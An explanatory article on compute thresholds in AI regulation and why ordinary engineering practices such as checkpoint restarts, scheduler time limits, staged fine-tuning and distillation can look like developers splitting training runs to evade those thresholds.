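# Ordinary AI engineering that looks like evasion of compute rules

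## Compute rules and why split workloads raise suspicion

Under several laws, whether an AI model is regulated depends on how much computation was used to train it. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. A developer can estimate the amount of computation before the work starts, and an outsider has some chance of checking it afterwards. It is much harder to know in advance how dangerous the finished model will be. The laws therefore set a computation threshold, and a developer whose model exceeds it must, for example, publish safety information or run extra tests. One proposed treaty would forbid training above its threshold altogether.

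A line like this gives some developers a reason to stay under it, or to appear to. They could split a large training job into pieces that each fall below the line and not disclose the total. But engineers also split training jobs for ordinary reasons. Machines fail partway through, models go through several rounds of improvement, a single site may not have enough electricity, and reusing an old model often costs less than training a new one. A cloud provider or regulator looking at the pieces from outside may have trouble telling evasion from ordinary engineering.

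### How to count training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed would then correspond to operations per second, which engineers use to rate chips.

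For most large language models a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token the model processes in training. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters to improve the next prediction takes about four more.

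Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, having trained its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 4.05 × 10^11 times 1.56 × 10^13 is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that Rahman (2026) gives in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a larger total, 10^26 operations, would occupy about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, running at 34% of their peak speed.

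The formula has no term for when or where the training happened, or in how many jobs. If Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B in ten equal, consecutive jobs, each job would have used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total would still have been 3.8 × 10^25. Each job would fall below a threshold of 10^25, but the model would have used nearly four times the threshold. A rule about models applies to the total, but a cloud provider mostly has records of workloads, meaning single jobs run on a set of chips, so someone has to add them up correctly.

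There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, published estimates typically cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase on a broad body of data. They leave out test runs and later fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on less data. Laws may count more than these estimates do, and they differ in what they count.

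### Where the lines stand

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. It does not measure harm. A large model can be harmless, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* therefore recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers a closer look.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*. Such a model is classed as having "systemic risk", and its developer must carry out safety evaluations and adversarial testing. Developers may contest the presumption, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The full article,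 which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces as *Article 51*, also lets the Commission place a model in this class by decision, whatever its compute, and requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary.

The European compute threshold did not change in 2026, although a law amending the Act took effect on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to that law, lists eleven changes, none of them to the threshold. When the Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, the lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal missed an opportunity to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025).

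California's threshold is ten times higher. The state's frontier AI law of September 2025, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), later fine-tuning counts toward that total. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a model, and those with yearly revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The figure may change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition. New York and Illinois had also enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). At the federal level, an executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January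 2025.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed a far stricter international agreement, which has not been adopted. As Rahman describes it, the agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP, and would allow training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under monitoring. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was 38 times the proposed limit but only 38% of the Californian threshold.

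The consequences of crossing the thresholds differ even more than the thresholds do. A developer who crosses the European or Californian threshold may continue training but must provide documents and carry out tests. Under the proposed treaty, the training itself would be the violation. Presumably, developers would then be more tempted to hide their training, and a mistaken accusation could do more damage.

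### The same workload with two different purposes

The term "structuring" comes from banking. Banks automatically report certain large transactions to the authorities, and structuring means breaking one transaction into several smaller ones to avoid a report. Heim and colleagues applied the word to customers who spread a training run over several data centres or cloud providers to evade regulation. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, define compute structuring as a technique in which developers split or modify workloads "for the purpose of avoiding regulation".

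Whether splitting a workload counts as structuring depends on the developer's purpose. Two developers might each train a model in ten consecutive jobs, saving the model at the end of one job and loading it at the start of the next. The first does this because the cluster's scheduling software ends every job after a week. The second does it because a week's work stays under the amount that the cloud provider reports. Only the second is structuring, even though the chips perform the same operations in the same order and the two sets of records could be identical.

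It is unclear how often anyone splits workloads to evade compute rules, or will in the future. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that new training methods have made parallel splitting much more feasible, but describes the likelihood of anyone trying it in practice as uncertain. Splitting workloads for ordinary engineering reasons is routine and takes three forms.

Sometimes the work is split over time, and a monitor finds a series of jobs that each start from the weights (the model's parameters) produced by the previous job. A developer using compute structuring to keep every job small would produce this pattern, but so would a developer restarting from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights and training state) after a machine failed. Training in planned stages produces a similar pattern, with a long first run followed by rounds of fine-tuning that may be months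 apart.

In other cases, chips at two or more sites train one model at the same time and exchange updates over a network. If such a run is spread over separate accounts or providers, it could look like several modest customers. But developers also have a legitimate reason to link sites, because one local power grid may not be able to supply a whole run. Rahman cites a feasibility study of 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable for that purpose. Hospitals or banks that cannot pool their records may do something similar on a small scale through federated learning, in which each institution keeps its own data and shares only model updates.

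The remaining way to split a workload is to move some of it into another model. A developer spends a lot of compute on one model, then uses it to produce a second, either by training the second on the first one's outputs, which is called distillation, or by starting from the first one's weights. The second model's training run, viewed alone, seems small for what the model can do. Companies routinely distil models to get versions that are cheaper to run. The European guidelines count the original model's compute towards the distilled model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

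Seferis and Fist list the first two shapes but not this one. They add masking, which means disguising a training job as something else, such as a weather simulation. Masking does not require splitting a workload, and the innocent work it resembles in this example is a real weather simulation.

### What a monitor can measure

Cloud providers know from billing which chips a customer rented and for how long. They usually record power use and network traffic, and some record how busy each chip was. A provider can use this information to estimate compute by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the hours rented and an assumed rate of use. Heim and colleagues point out that the result is an upper bound. The same chips could have spent the same month on one large training run, several small ones, or answering users' questions with a finished model. Telling these apart would require the customer's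 code, data and training settings, which providers by design do not normally inspect.

One proposed way around this is a hardware verdict, a yes-or-no answer on compliance that a secure chip computes without revealing the code, data or weights. The chip would run the workload inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot look into. It would count the operations, compare the count with a limit, and sign the answer with a cryptographic key so that a regulator can check that the answer is genuine. Nvidia's H100 already has a trusted execution environment, and Heim and colleagues note that only the result of the check would need to leave it. Counting compute this way for regulators is much less mature. According to the review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), one design could prove that a chip had not performed certain operations, but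 the wider framework behind it is at an early stage.

If all of it worked perfectly, the regulator would know whether a workload had used more than 10^25 operations, but not why the workload stopped where it did, because the verdict is based only on the number of operations. The verdict also depends on the rule programmed into the chip. Ten small jobs would each pass a rule applied to one job at a time, but together they may violate a rule that adds up every job in a model's lineage, the record of which earlier models and runs it was built from. Under either rule, the chip does not distinguish a developer whose machines kept failing from one who was hiding the total.

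Even counting training compute takes some judgement, because someone has to define it before a chip can apply the definition. The same review warns that the boundary between training a model and running it may become unreliable as developers get more capability from computation done after training.

The secrecy also has a drawback for honest developers. Reporting only a yes or no protects their trade secrets, but it leaves out the failure logs and correspondence with the power company that would explain an odd-looking pattern, so developers have to supply that evidence separately.

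### False alarms, misses and lawful planning

A monitor can flag a compliant workload as a violation (a false alarm) or fail to flag an actual violation (a miss). A more sensitive monitor has fewer misses but usually more false alarms.

Some false alarms come from bad measurement, as when a monitor mistakes a physics simulation for training. Others come from wrong inferences about accurate measurements. For example, a monitor might correctly find ten training jobs by one customer, add them together, and report a single concealed run, when the customer was training ten unrelated models.

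Seferis and Fist argue that if future models could be dangerous, some unneeded inspections are acceptable to avoid missing a hidden run, and that the burden stays small because so few companies can afford training at this scale. Heim and colleagues worry more about false alarms. They think even a 5% error rate may be too high, because wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator can have serious consequences. The disagreement is partly about what happens after a flag. For Seferis and Fist the next step is an inspection, and a false alarm that ends in a few questions does little harm. Wrongly stopping a training run worth tens of millions of dollars would be very expensive.

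The definition itself is also a problem. Read literally, "modifying a workload for the purpose of avoiding regulation" would cover a developer who plans a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP because the European duties begin at 10^25. That developer has hidden nothing, and the presumption does not apply because the true total is below the threshold. Legislators also expect this sort of planning. California's Department of Technology must consider in its yearly review, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and developers who can tell in advance can also plan to stay below the threshold.

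In concealment, by contrast, the true total exceeds the threshold, and the developer arranges or describes the work to hide this from the authorities. California's SB 53 makes one version of this harder, because its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started training and "intends to use" more than the threshold amount. Such a developer is covered from the first job, however small.

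A developer who crosses a compute threshold by miscounting falls between these two cases. This is an easy mistake to make without an agreed standard of measurement. It may well breach the rule, but it is not structuring unless the developer meant to evade the rule. SB 53 draws a similar distinction for false statements about catastrophic risk, which it prohibits unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. It has no similar exception for honest mistakes in counting operations.

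## Stopping and restarting: checkpoints, failures and job time limits

Large training runs stop and restart often, in some cases several times a day. They stop because a chip fails, a job reaches the computing centre's time limit, or an engineer halts the run to change the code. The developer then starts a new job from a checkpoint. Over weeks, this produces a series of short jobs that a monitor could mistake for structuring.

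### What a checkpoint holds and how a run resumes

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and then adjust the model's weights. A long run can take more than 100,000 steps.

To carry on from a given step, the chips need more than the weights. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk about training on the machines of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, lists the contents:

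- the model's weights;
- the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, which takes up about twice as much space as the weights themselves;
- the step number and the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each point in the run;
- the position in the training data and the state of the random number generator, so that the resumed run continues with the same sequence of text.

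The extra contents make checkpoints large. In 2022, the research collaboration BigScience trained BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The model's weights took up 329 gigabytes, but a full checkpoint took up 2.3 terabytes, seven times as much, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. A checkpoint of Foreman's 20-billion-parameter model took up 232 gigabytes, and training paused for about 24 seconds while the chips wrote each one to storage. Copying the data into the machines' ordinary memory first, then writing it to storage in the background, cut the pause to about five seconds.

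After a failure, software or an engineer identifies the faulty machine, and the scheduler (the program that assigns machines to jobs) supplies a replacement. The chips reconnect to one another, each loads its share of the latest complete checkpoint, and training continues from there, repeating any steps completed after that checkpoint. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives timings for this process at Meta. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI training.) Finding a replacement could take up to five minutes unless spare machines were standing by. Reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart could last several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

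Activation checkpointing, also known as gradient checkpointing, has nothing to do with restarts despite its name. In the first half of each training step, the model produces intermediate results, called activations, which the chips need again in the second half. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so with activation checkpointing the chips keep only some and recompute the rest when needed. This doesn't leave a file that anyone could use to resume the run. It does increase the number of operations the chips perform, which matters to anyone counting them. Developers use the method only when memory is short. Meta, for example, did not need it to train Llama 3 on texts of up to 8,000 tokens.

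### How often to save

Saving rarely means losing a lot of work in a crash, and saving often means spending a lot of time on writing. Suppose that each write stops training for δ minutes, that the developer saves every τ minutes, and that the run fails every M minutes on average. Writing then takes up a share δ/τ of the time. A failure can strike anywhere between two saves, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, τ/2, and it does this once every M minutes. Together:

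wasted share ≈ δ/τ + τ/(2M)

Longer intervals shrink the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, which gives the Young–Daly rule:

τ ≈ √(2 × δ × M)

Young proposed the formula in 1974, and Daly later refined it to allow for recovery time, as *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) recounts.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two clusters at Meta where writing a checkpoint took about five minutes and jobs on 1,024 chips failed every 7.9 hours (474 minutes) on average. With these figures, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 5 × 474), or about 69 minutes. Larger jobs on these clusters typically saved every hour, which is close. Even at the best interval, a 1,024-chip job would lose about 7% of its time to writing checkpoints and another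 7% to repeating lost work.

Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, show that the rule also maximizes the machine's useful running time, as long as writing a checkpoint is much quicker than recovering from a failure, and recovery is much quicker than the usual gap between failures. The rule assumes that someone notices errors promptly. If a faulty chip corrupts the numbers for hours before anyone finds out, the newest checkpoints may contain the error, and the developer then has to go back to an older one.

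The faster a job can write a checkpoint, the shorter the best interval between checkpoints. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, cut the pause in training for each save to a few hundredths of a second, which made it practical to save after every step. A job can therefore write thousands of checkpoints without stopping. A monitor can't infer the number of jobs from the number of checkpoint files, which reflects how much work the developer was prepared to lose in a crash.

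### How often large runs fail

Meta's paper on Llama 3, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has one of the most detailed public records of training failures. It covers 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, during which the run stopped 466 times, or once every 2.8 hours on average. Forty-seven of the stops were planned, for reasons such as firmware upgrades and changes to the training data. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled nearly all of the restarts, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. The run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

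The chips in a run usually work in lockstep, so one failure stops all of them. Doubling the number of chips cuts the average time before a failure by about half. Kokolis and colleagues checked this against 11 months of records covering four million jobs. Jobs on eight chips ran for 47.7 days on average before a failure, compared with 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 chips.

The figures below are only roughly comparable because they come from different hardware and the sources define interruptions differently. Some of the averages are calculated from the totals.

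| Run or cluster | Chips | Interruptions | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (Hugging Face) | 384 | 1–2 chip failures a week | 3.5 to 7 days |
| Meta research clusters (Kokolis and colleagues) | 1,024 | infrastructure failures only | 7.9 hours |
| ByteDance, three-month run (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 | 175 | about 12 hours |
| ByteDance, one-month run (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 | 125 | about 6 hours |
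| Llama 3.1 405B (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 16,384 | 466 in 54 days | 2.8 hours |
| Later Meta run (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | about 2.6 hours |
| Meta at larger scale (Salpekar and colleagues) | 100,000 | not given | 18 minutes |

The last figure is worse than proportional scaling would suggest. With eight chips per server, scaling up the failure rate of the 32,000-chip run gives a failure about every 50 minutes at 100,000 chips. *SPARe* (2026) extrapolates from the Llama 3 failure rate and estimates a failure every 30 minutes at 96,000 chips and every five minutes at 600,000. All these estimates imply dozens of failures a day in a run of around 100,000 chips.

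Engineers sometimes stop training jobs on purpose. Wan and colleagues counted incidents in 778,135 training jobs at ByteDance over three months, and 17% of the incidents were deliberate restarts to change the code or data. In one case, faults and adjustments split a model's training on about 1,000 chips into 28 separate runs over ten days.

Some newer systems avoid stopping the whole run when a chip fails. Salpekar and colleagues divide the chips into groups, each with its own copy of the model, so that only the failed chip's group restarts while the others keep training. With about 98,000 chips, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. If the method spreads, a monitor may find fewer complete stops in the largest runs, and more cases where a few thousand chips drop out for some minutes and rejoin.

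### A counter that starts again at zero

Imagine a monitoring device that counts the operations in each job and resets when a new job begins. While training Llama 3.1 405B, each of the 16,384 chips performed about 400 trillion operations per second, and an interruption came about every 10,000 seconds. The compute in an average uninterrupted stretch was therefore:

16,384 × 4 × 10^14 × 10,000 ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

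The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 150 times larger than one of these jobs, and California's is about 1,500 times larger. The device would report hundreds of small jobs, even though the model's total was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Waiting for an unusually long stretch without a failure would not help. To perform 10^25 operations in one job, the chips would have had to run for almost 18 days without stopping. If failures happen at random with the same average time between them, the chance that any given stretch lasts that long is less than one in 10^60. Reaching even the proposed treaty's much lower limit of 10^24 FLOP would take 42 hours, and only about one stretch in four million would last that long. Real failures come in bursts, so these odds are rough, but no plausible correction would make a long enough stretch likely.

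A bigger cluster would not trip the counter either. More chips do more work per hour, but the cluster also fails sooner, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The Llama 3 run completed about 46,000 chip-hours between interruptions. A cluster of 100,000 chips failing every 18 minutes would complete only 30,000, so it would do less work per job. The ByteDance run with the longest gaps between interruptions reached about 120,000 chip-hours, which at the Llama 3 speed is still under 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Faster or more reliable chips would increase the compute per job, but even the ByteDance figure would have to rise more than fiftyfold to reach the European threshold.

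A counter of this kind would fail even if the developer had nothing to hide, so a useful one has to carry its total over from one job to the next. Cluster operators already do something similar. Kokolis and colleagues group all the jobs in one training task into a "job run" to measure how efficiently the run used its time. When a hardware check ends a job on Meta's research clusters, the scheduler restarts it under the same job number, so the two are easy to link, but other jobs in the same run may have different numbers.

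### Time limits, borrowed chips and moved runs

Public supercomputers serve many research groups, and they commonly limit how long a single job may run. NHR@ZIB, a public computing centre in Berlin, allows 24 hours on its A100 chips, and on the same page refers users to instructions for getting past the limit with linked jobs. According to NHR@ZIB's *Advanced options*, a linked job starts once enough machines are free and a condition is met, such as the successful end of an earlier job. GWDG, a centre in Göttingen, allows 48 hours on most of its machines. Users can get an extension only in exceptional circumstances, by writing in with a reason, according to GWDG's *Job runtimes and QoS*. A researcher who wants to train for a month at centres like these has little choice but to split the work, and may be following the operator's own advice.

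BigScience trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer that sorts jobs into classes by length. On the part of the machine without GPUs, for example, jobs of more than 20 hours must go into a separate class, according to *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026). *tr8 104B.slurm*, the script BigScience published for an earlier model with 104 billion parameters, makes the training program exit after 1,190 minutes, ten minutes short of 20 hours. The margin presumably let the program save its work before the scheduler cut it off.

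BLOOM took about three and a half months to train. Split into 20-hour jobs, that would be about 130 jobs, all continuing the same model and nearly all the same length. A monitor looking for structuring might well flag such a series. But by the 6 × N × D formula, BLOOM's total was about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, under 4% of the European threshold, and the training ended in July 2022, two years before the EU AI Act became law.

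Sharing a machine also makes the gaps between jobs irregular. Whenever an error interrupted the training of Salamandra, a family of open language models, someone had to submit a new job by hand. After the cluster opened to other users, that job had to wait until enough machines were free, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). A pause of some hours between jobs may mean that other researchers were using the machines, or that nobody was at work when the run stopped.

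Companies have similar rules for their own staff. Meta's research clusters end every job after seven days, and after two hours the scheduler may interrupt a job to make room for a more important one. Kokolis and colleagues found that 10% of jobs ended this way. One job on 1,024 chips failed and restarted 35 times, and its restarts interrupted other jobs 548 times. The owners of those jobs had short, broken-up records because of faults in another user's job.

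Cloud customers can save money with a similar arrangement. Providers sell spare machines, known as spot instances, at a discount but can take them back at short notice. Wan and colleagues mention two systems for training on such machines. Bamboo has chips duplicate some of one another's work so that training can continue when a machine is taken back, and Parcae rearranges the work beforehand. The largest runs probably seldom use spot instances, because they need thousands of closely connected chips at once, but smaller runs that use them can be very fragmented.

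Developers also move runs between chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 chips in one configuration and on 16,384 in others. Foreman describes converters that let a run resume with its work divided differently among the chips. After a move, counters built into the new chips have no record of the earlier work, and the old chips appear to have stopped partway through a job.

### The traces that honest restarts leave

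The clearest evidence linking two jobs is their weights. If the second job continues the first, it starts by loading weights identical to those in one of the first job's checkpoints, and anyone with access to both can compare them. A match shows that the jobs belong to the same run and that their compute should be added together, but not why the first job stopped. The comparison needs some care when a run has moved to a different arrangement of chips, because a converter may have split the same weights across files differently.

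Timing can help to identify why a job stopped, because breakdowns come at irregular intervals. If they struck the Llama 3 run at random every 2.8 hours on average, about 30% of the stretches between them would last less than an hour and about 12% would last more than six. The failure rate can also change over time. On one of Meta's research clusters, it varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 machine-days within a year. Time limits produce regular lengths, with job after job ending at 20 or 24 hours. This regularity is not suspicious if it matches the operator's published limit. Job lengths can still vary under a time limit, because some software adjusts the limit while a job is running. *An Autonomy Loop for Dynamic HPC Job Time Limit Adjustment* (2025) proposes a program that extends a job so it can reach its next checkpoint, or ends it early, to avoid losing work at the cut-off.

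Hardware faults usually leave records. On Meta's research clusters, automatic checks examine each machine every five minutes. If a check finds a serious fault, the cluster takes the machine out of service and restarts its jobs elsewhere. The operator can then match the end of a job to a time, a machine and an error code. But even an honest developer's records can have gaps. Kokolis and colleagues found that many hardware failures had no identified cause, in some cases probably because the machine stopped responding before a check could report the problem.

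In an example Foreman gives from May 2026, a training job on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer logged its 37th step at 21:06 and then stopped producing output, with no error message. After 30 minutes, a watchdog program ended that attempt, replaced one machine on a guess, and started again within seconds. The second attempt reached step 296 and stopped at 21:57 for an unrelated reason: the job had reached its time limit.

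Deliberate restarts leave a different record from failures, because the code or settings change. ByteDance records every such change in a database. Its engineers also hold less urgent changes until the next breakdown, to avoid an extra stop. A job that ended with a hardware fault may therefore be followed by one with different code, and a monitor could easily mistake the change for the real reason the first job ended.

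Honest restarts often repeat steps. If a run crashes at step 1,070 and its last checkpoint is from step 1,000, the next job begins at step 1,001, and the logs of the two jobs overlap by 70 steps. BLOOM's developers saved a checkpoint every three hours and lost an hour and a half of work per crash on average. ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back several steps on purpose after changing the code, to check that the new version reproduces the old results bit for bit. In ordinary training, though, small differences between the two versions of a repeated step are normal. Salpekar and colleagues had to switch off several speed optimisations before repeated runs would produce equivalent checkpoints.

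## Training in stages: fine-tuning and successive versions

Developers also stop training on purpose, change the data or the method, and train the saved model further. Most large language models go through several such stages before release, and many go through more afterwards.

### From raw text to a finished model

In pre-training, the first stage, a model starts with random weights and learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, which gives it most of its knowledge. Continued training, often called mid-training, keeps the same task but uses longer documents and text selected for quality.

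The remaining stages are known together as post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and a program or another model scores each attempt. A common method has the model try the same task several times and compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

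Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If every attempt fails, the scores are all equal, so the model learns nothing from that task. Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, covers every stage after pre-training.

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published unusually full records of the process for six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23.6 billion of them for each token. For models like this, N in the 6 × N × D formula is the smaller number, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). The last column below applies the formula to the team's token counts.

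| Stage | Starting weights | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, phase 1 | random | 7.05 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Pre-training, phase 2 | end of phase 1 | 8.05 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Mid-training, texts up to 32,000 tokens | average of four late checkpoints | 1.09 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Mid-training, up to 128,000 tokens | previous stage | 0.50 trillion | 7 × 10^22 |
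| Mid-training, up to 512,000 tokens | previous stage | 0.32 trillion | 5 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, five runs | end of mid-training | about 3 billion in the tool-use run | 6 × 10^20 in that run |
| Supervised fine-tuning | the five results merged | 0.33 trillion | 5 × 10^22 |

The reinforcement learning figure is a rough estimate. The tool-use run had 100 steps of 2,048 attempts, each around 15,000 tokens long. Producing the attempts adds about 2N operations per token to the usual 6N for training, for a total of about 8N. The other four runs covered search, office work, scientific reasoning and instruction following. The team merged the five resulting models into one and tested it. The merged model had several gaps, including trouble with some unfamiliar formats for using software tools, and the team used the last stage to address them.

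Other developers put supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek used this sequence to train a separate expert model for each field, starting each one from the same base model. It then combined the experts by distillation.

### Why developers keep training the same model

Some of the reasons for training in stages apply before a model is released. The K2 Team changed its data halfway through pre-training, adding more web text and replacing some source code with explanations of how code works. Long documents come late in training because, in a standard model, the computation needed to relate each token to all the earlier ones grows with the square of the text's length. Teaching the model language on short texts and lengthening them at the end takes less compute.

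Testing also reveals faults that a short extra stage can fix. Two of the smaller K2-Horizon models tended to get stuck repeating themselves, and a brief round of training on examples of those loops almost eliminated the problem. A model from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, sometimes tried to use tools that did not exist. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company inserted a reminder of the available tools at the point of the mistake, then trained the model to behave as if it had seen the reminder.

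Developers also build on existing models to serve specialised customers. Cursor needed a model that was good at programming and cheap to run, so it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint but was trained on 25 times as many artificial practice tasks. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale, using GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series.

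Making any of these changes by retraining from scratch would take far more compute than building on an existing model. The last stage of K2-Horizon took about 2% as much compute as its pre-training. DeepSeek made its V3.2 model cheaper to run on long texts by training an existing checkpoint on another 944 billion tokens (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025), about 6% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in the original V3's pre-training. Developers do eventually train from scratch when they want a larger model. When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it was already training a successor from scratch with ten times the total compute.

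### How much compute the later stages use

Fine-tuning used to add little compute to a model's training. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) looked at three families of fine-tuned models and found that fine-tuning took less than 10% as much compute as the original training in each. In some recent open models, post-training still uses less than 1% as many tokens as pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 37.5 billion post-training tokens for SmolLM3, against 8 trillion in pre-training, and 45 billion against 5.93 trillion for Olmo 3. Mid-training varies much more, from 150 billion tokens for Olmo 3 to 3.2 trillion for SmolLM3.

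Reinforcement learning has raised post-training's share of training compute, in some cases greatly. In a 2025 article with Google DeepMind staff, the research group Epoch AI estimated that pre-training had made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU AI Act was drafted. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of its pre-training budget. In *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Cursor reported using more compute for post-training than had gone into pre-training the base model. A Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the compute for Composer 2 came from the base, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's own training, which included mid-training as well as reinforcement learning,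 would then have used about three times as much compute as the base.

Cursor is probably an extreme case, since it got its base model from someone else and could spend nearly everything on later stages. Xiaomi trained its own base model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the larger of two models, which has 42 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens. The pre-training would have cost about $17 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and chips running at a quarter of their peak speed, both within the ranges Epoch AI assumes for such estimates. Reinforcement learning would then have cost around 15% as much, give or take a factor of two. A single reinforcement learning step processed about 3 billion tokens, as many as the whole K2-Horizon tool-use run.

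Reinforcement learning accounts for a smaller share of training operations than of training cost. The model has to generate its attempts one token at a time, which leaves much of each chip idle. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pre-training. A cloud provider that estimates operations from chip-hours at a single assumed rate would therefore tend to overestimate the operations used in reinforcement learning.

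### A chain of jobs below the threshold

No training stage of K2-Horizon's largest model reached an eighth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The total, about 2.5 × 10^24, was also well below the threshold, so dividing the training into stages did not hide a crossing. But pre-training for Xiaomi's larger model comes to 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula. If a developer with the same base model used another third as much compute on later stages, the total would cross the threshold even though no single job did. A monitor could easily mistake that for structuring. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that developers could use extensive fine-tuning to get around a threshold that does not count it.

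The first phase of K2-Horizon's pre-training comes to 9.98 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit of 10^24 in the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed. A monitor enforcing that treaty might well flag a job that ended there, but the match is a coincidence. The team stopped at that point to change the data, and the second phase alone exceeded the limit.

Linking the stages can be harder than linking restarts after a crash. The second phase kept the weights but discarded the optimiser's state and restarted the step count at one, as a new run would. Mid-training then began from an average of four checkpoints, so its starting weights did not match any of them. A monitor that only looked for identical weights would miss the connection, although it could check for it by repeating the averaging if the developer supplied the four files and the method.

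To a cloud provider, much of reinforcement learning may look like a finished model answering customers' questions rather than training. Xiaomi, for example, spent 44% of its reinforcement learning budget on generating attempts and 13% on grading them.

The explanation for a planned change of stage is in the training settings. At each change, K2-Horizon's records show a new data mix, a longer maximum text length or a different training method. Hardware logs are little help in explaining these changes, because nothing broke.

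### When an adaptation becomes a new model

A small adaptation might use a few thousand examples to change a model's tone or teach it to fill in one company's forms. K2-Horizon's instruction-following run used 15,000 prompts to teach the model skills such as keeping to a word limit and admitting when it did not know an answer. This kind of training has a narrow aim and mostly changes how the model uses what it already knows.

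Composer 2 is much closer to a new model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 on a large amount of data, mostly code, to add knowledge. It then used reinforcement learning on a wide range of programming tasks, adjusting all of the model's weights. Cursor launched the result under its own name without mentioning Kimi, and a co-founder later called the omission "a miss".

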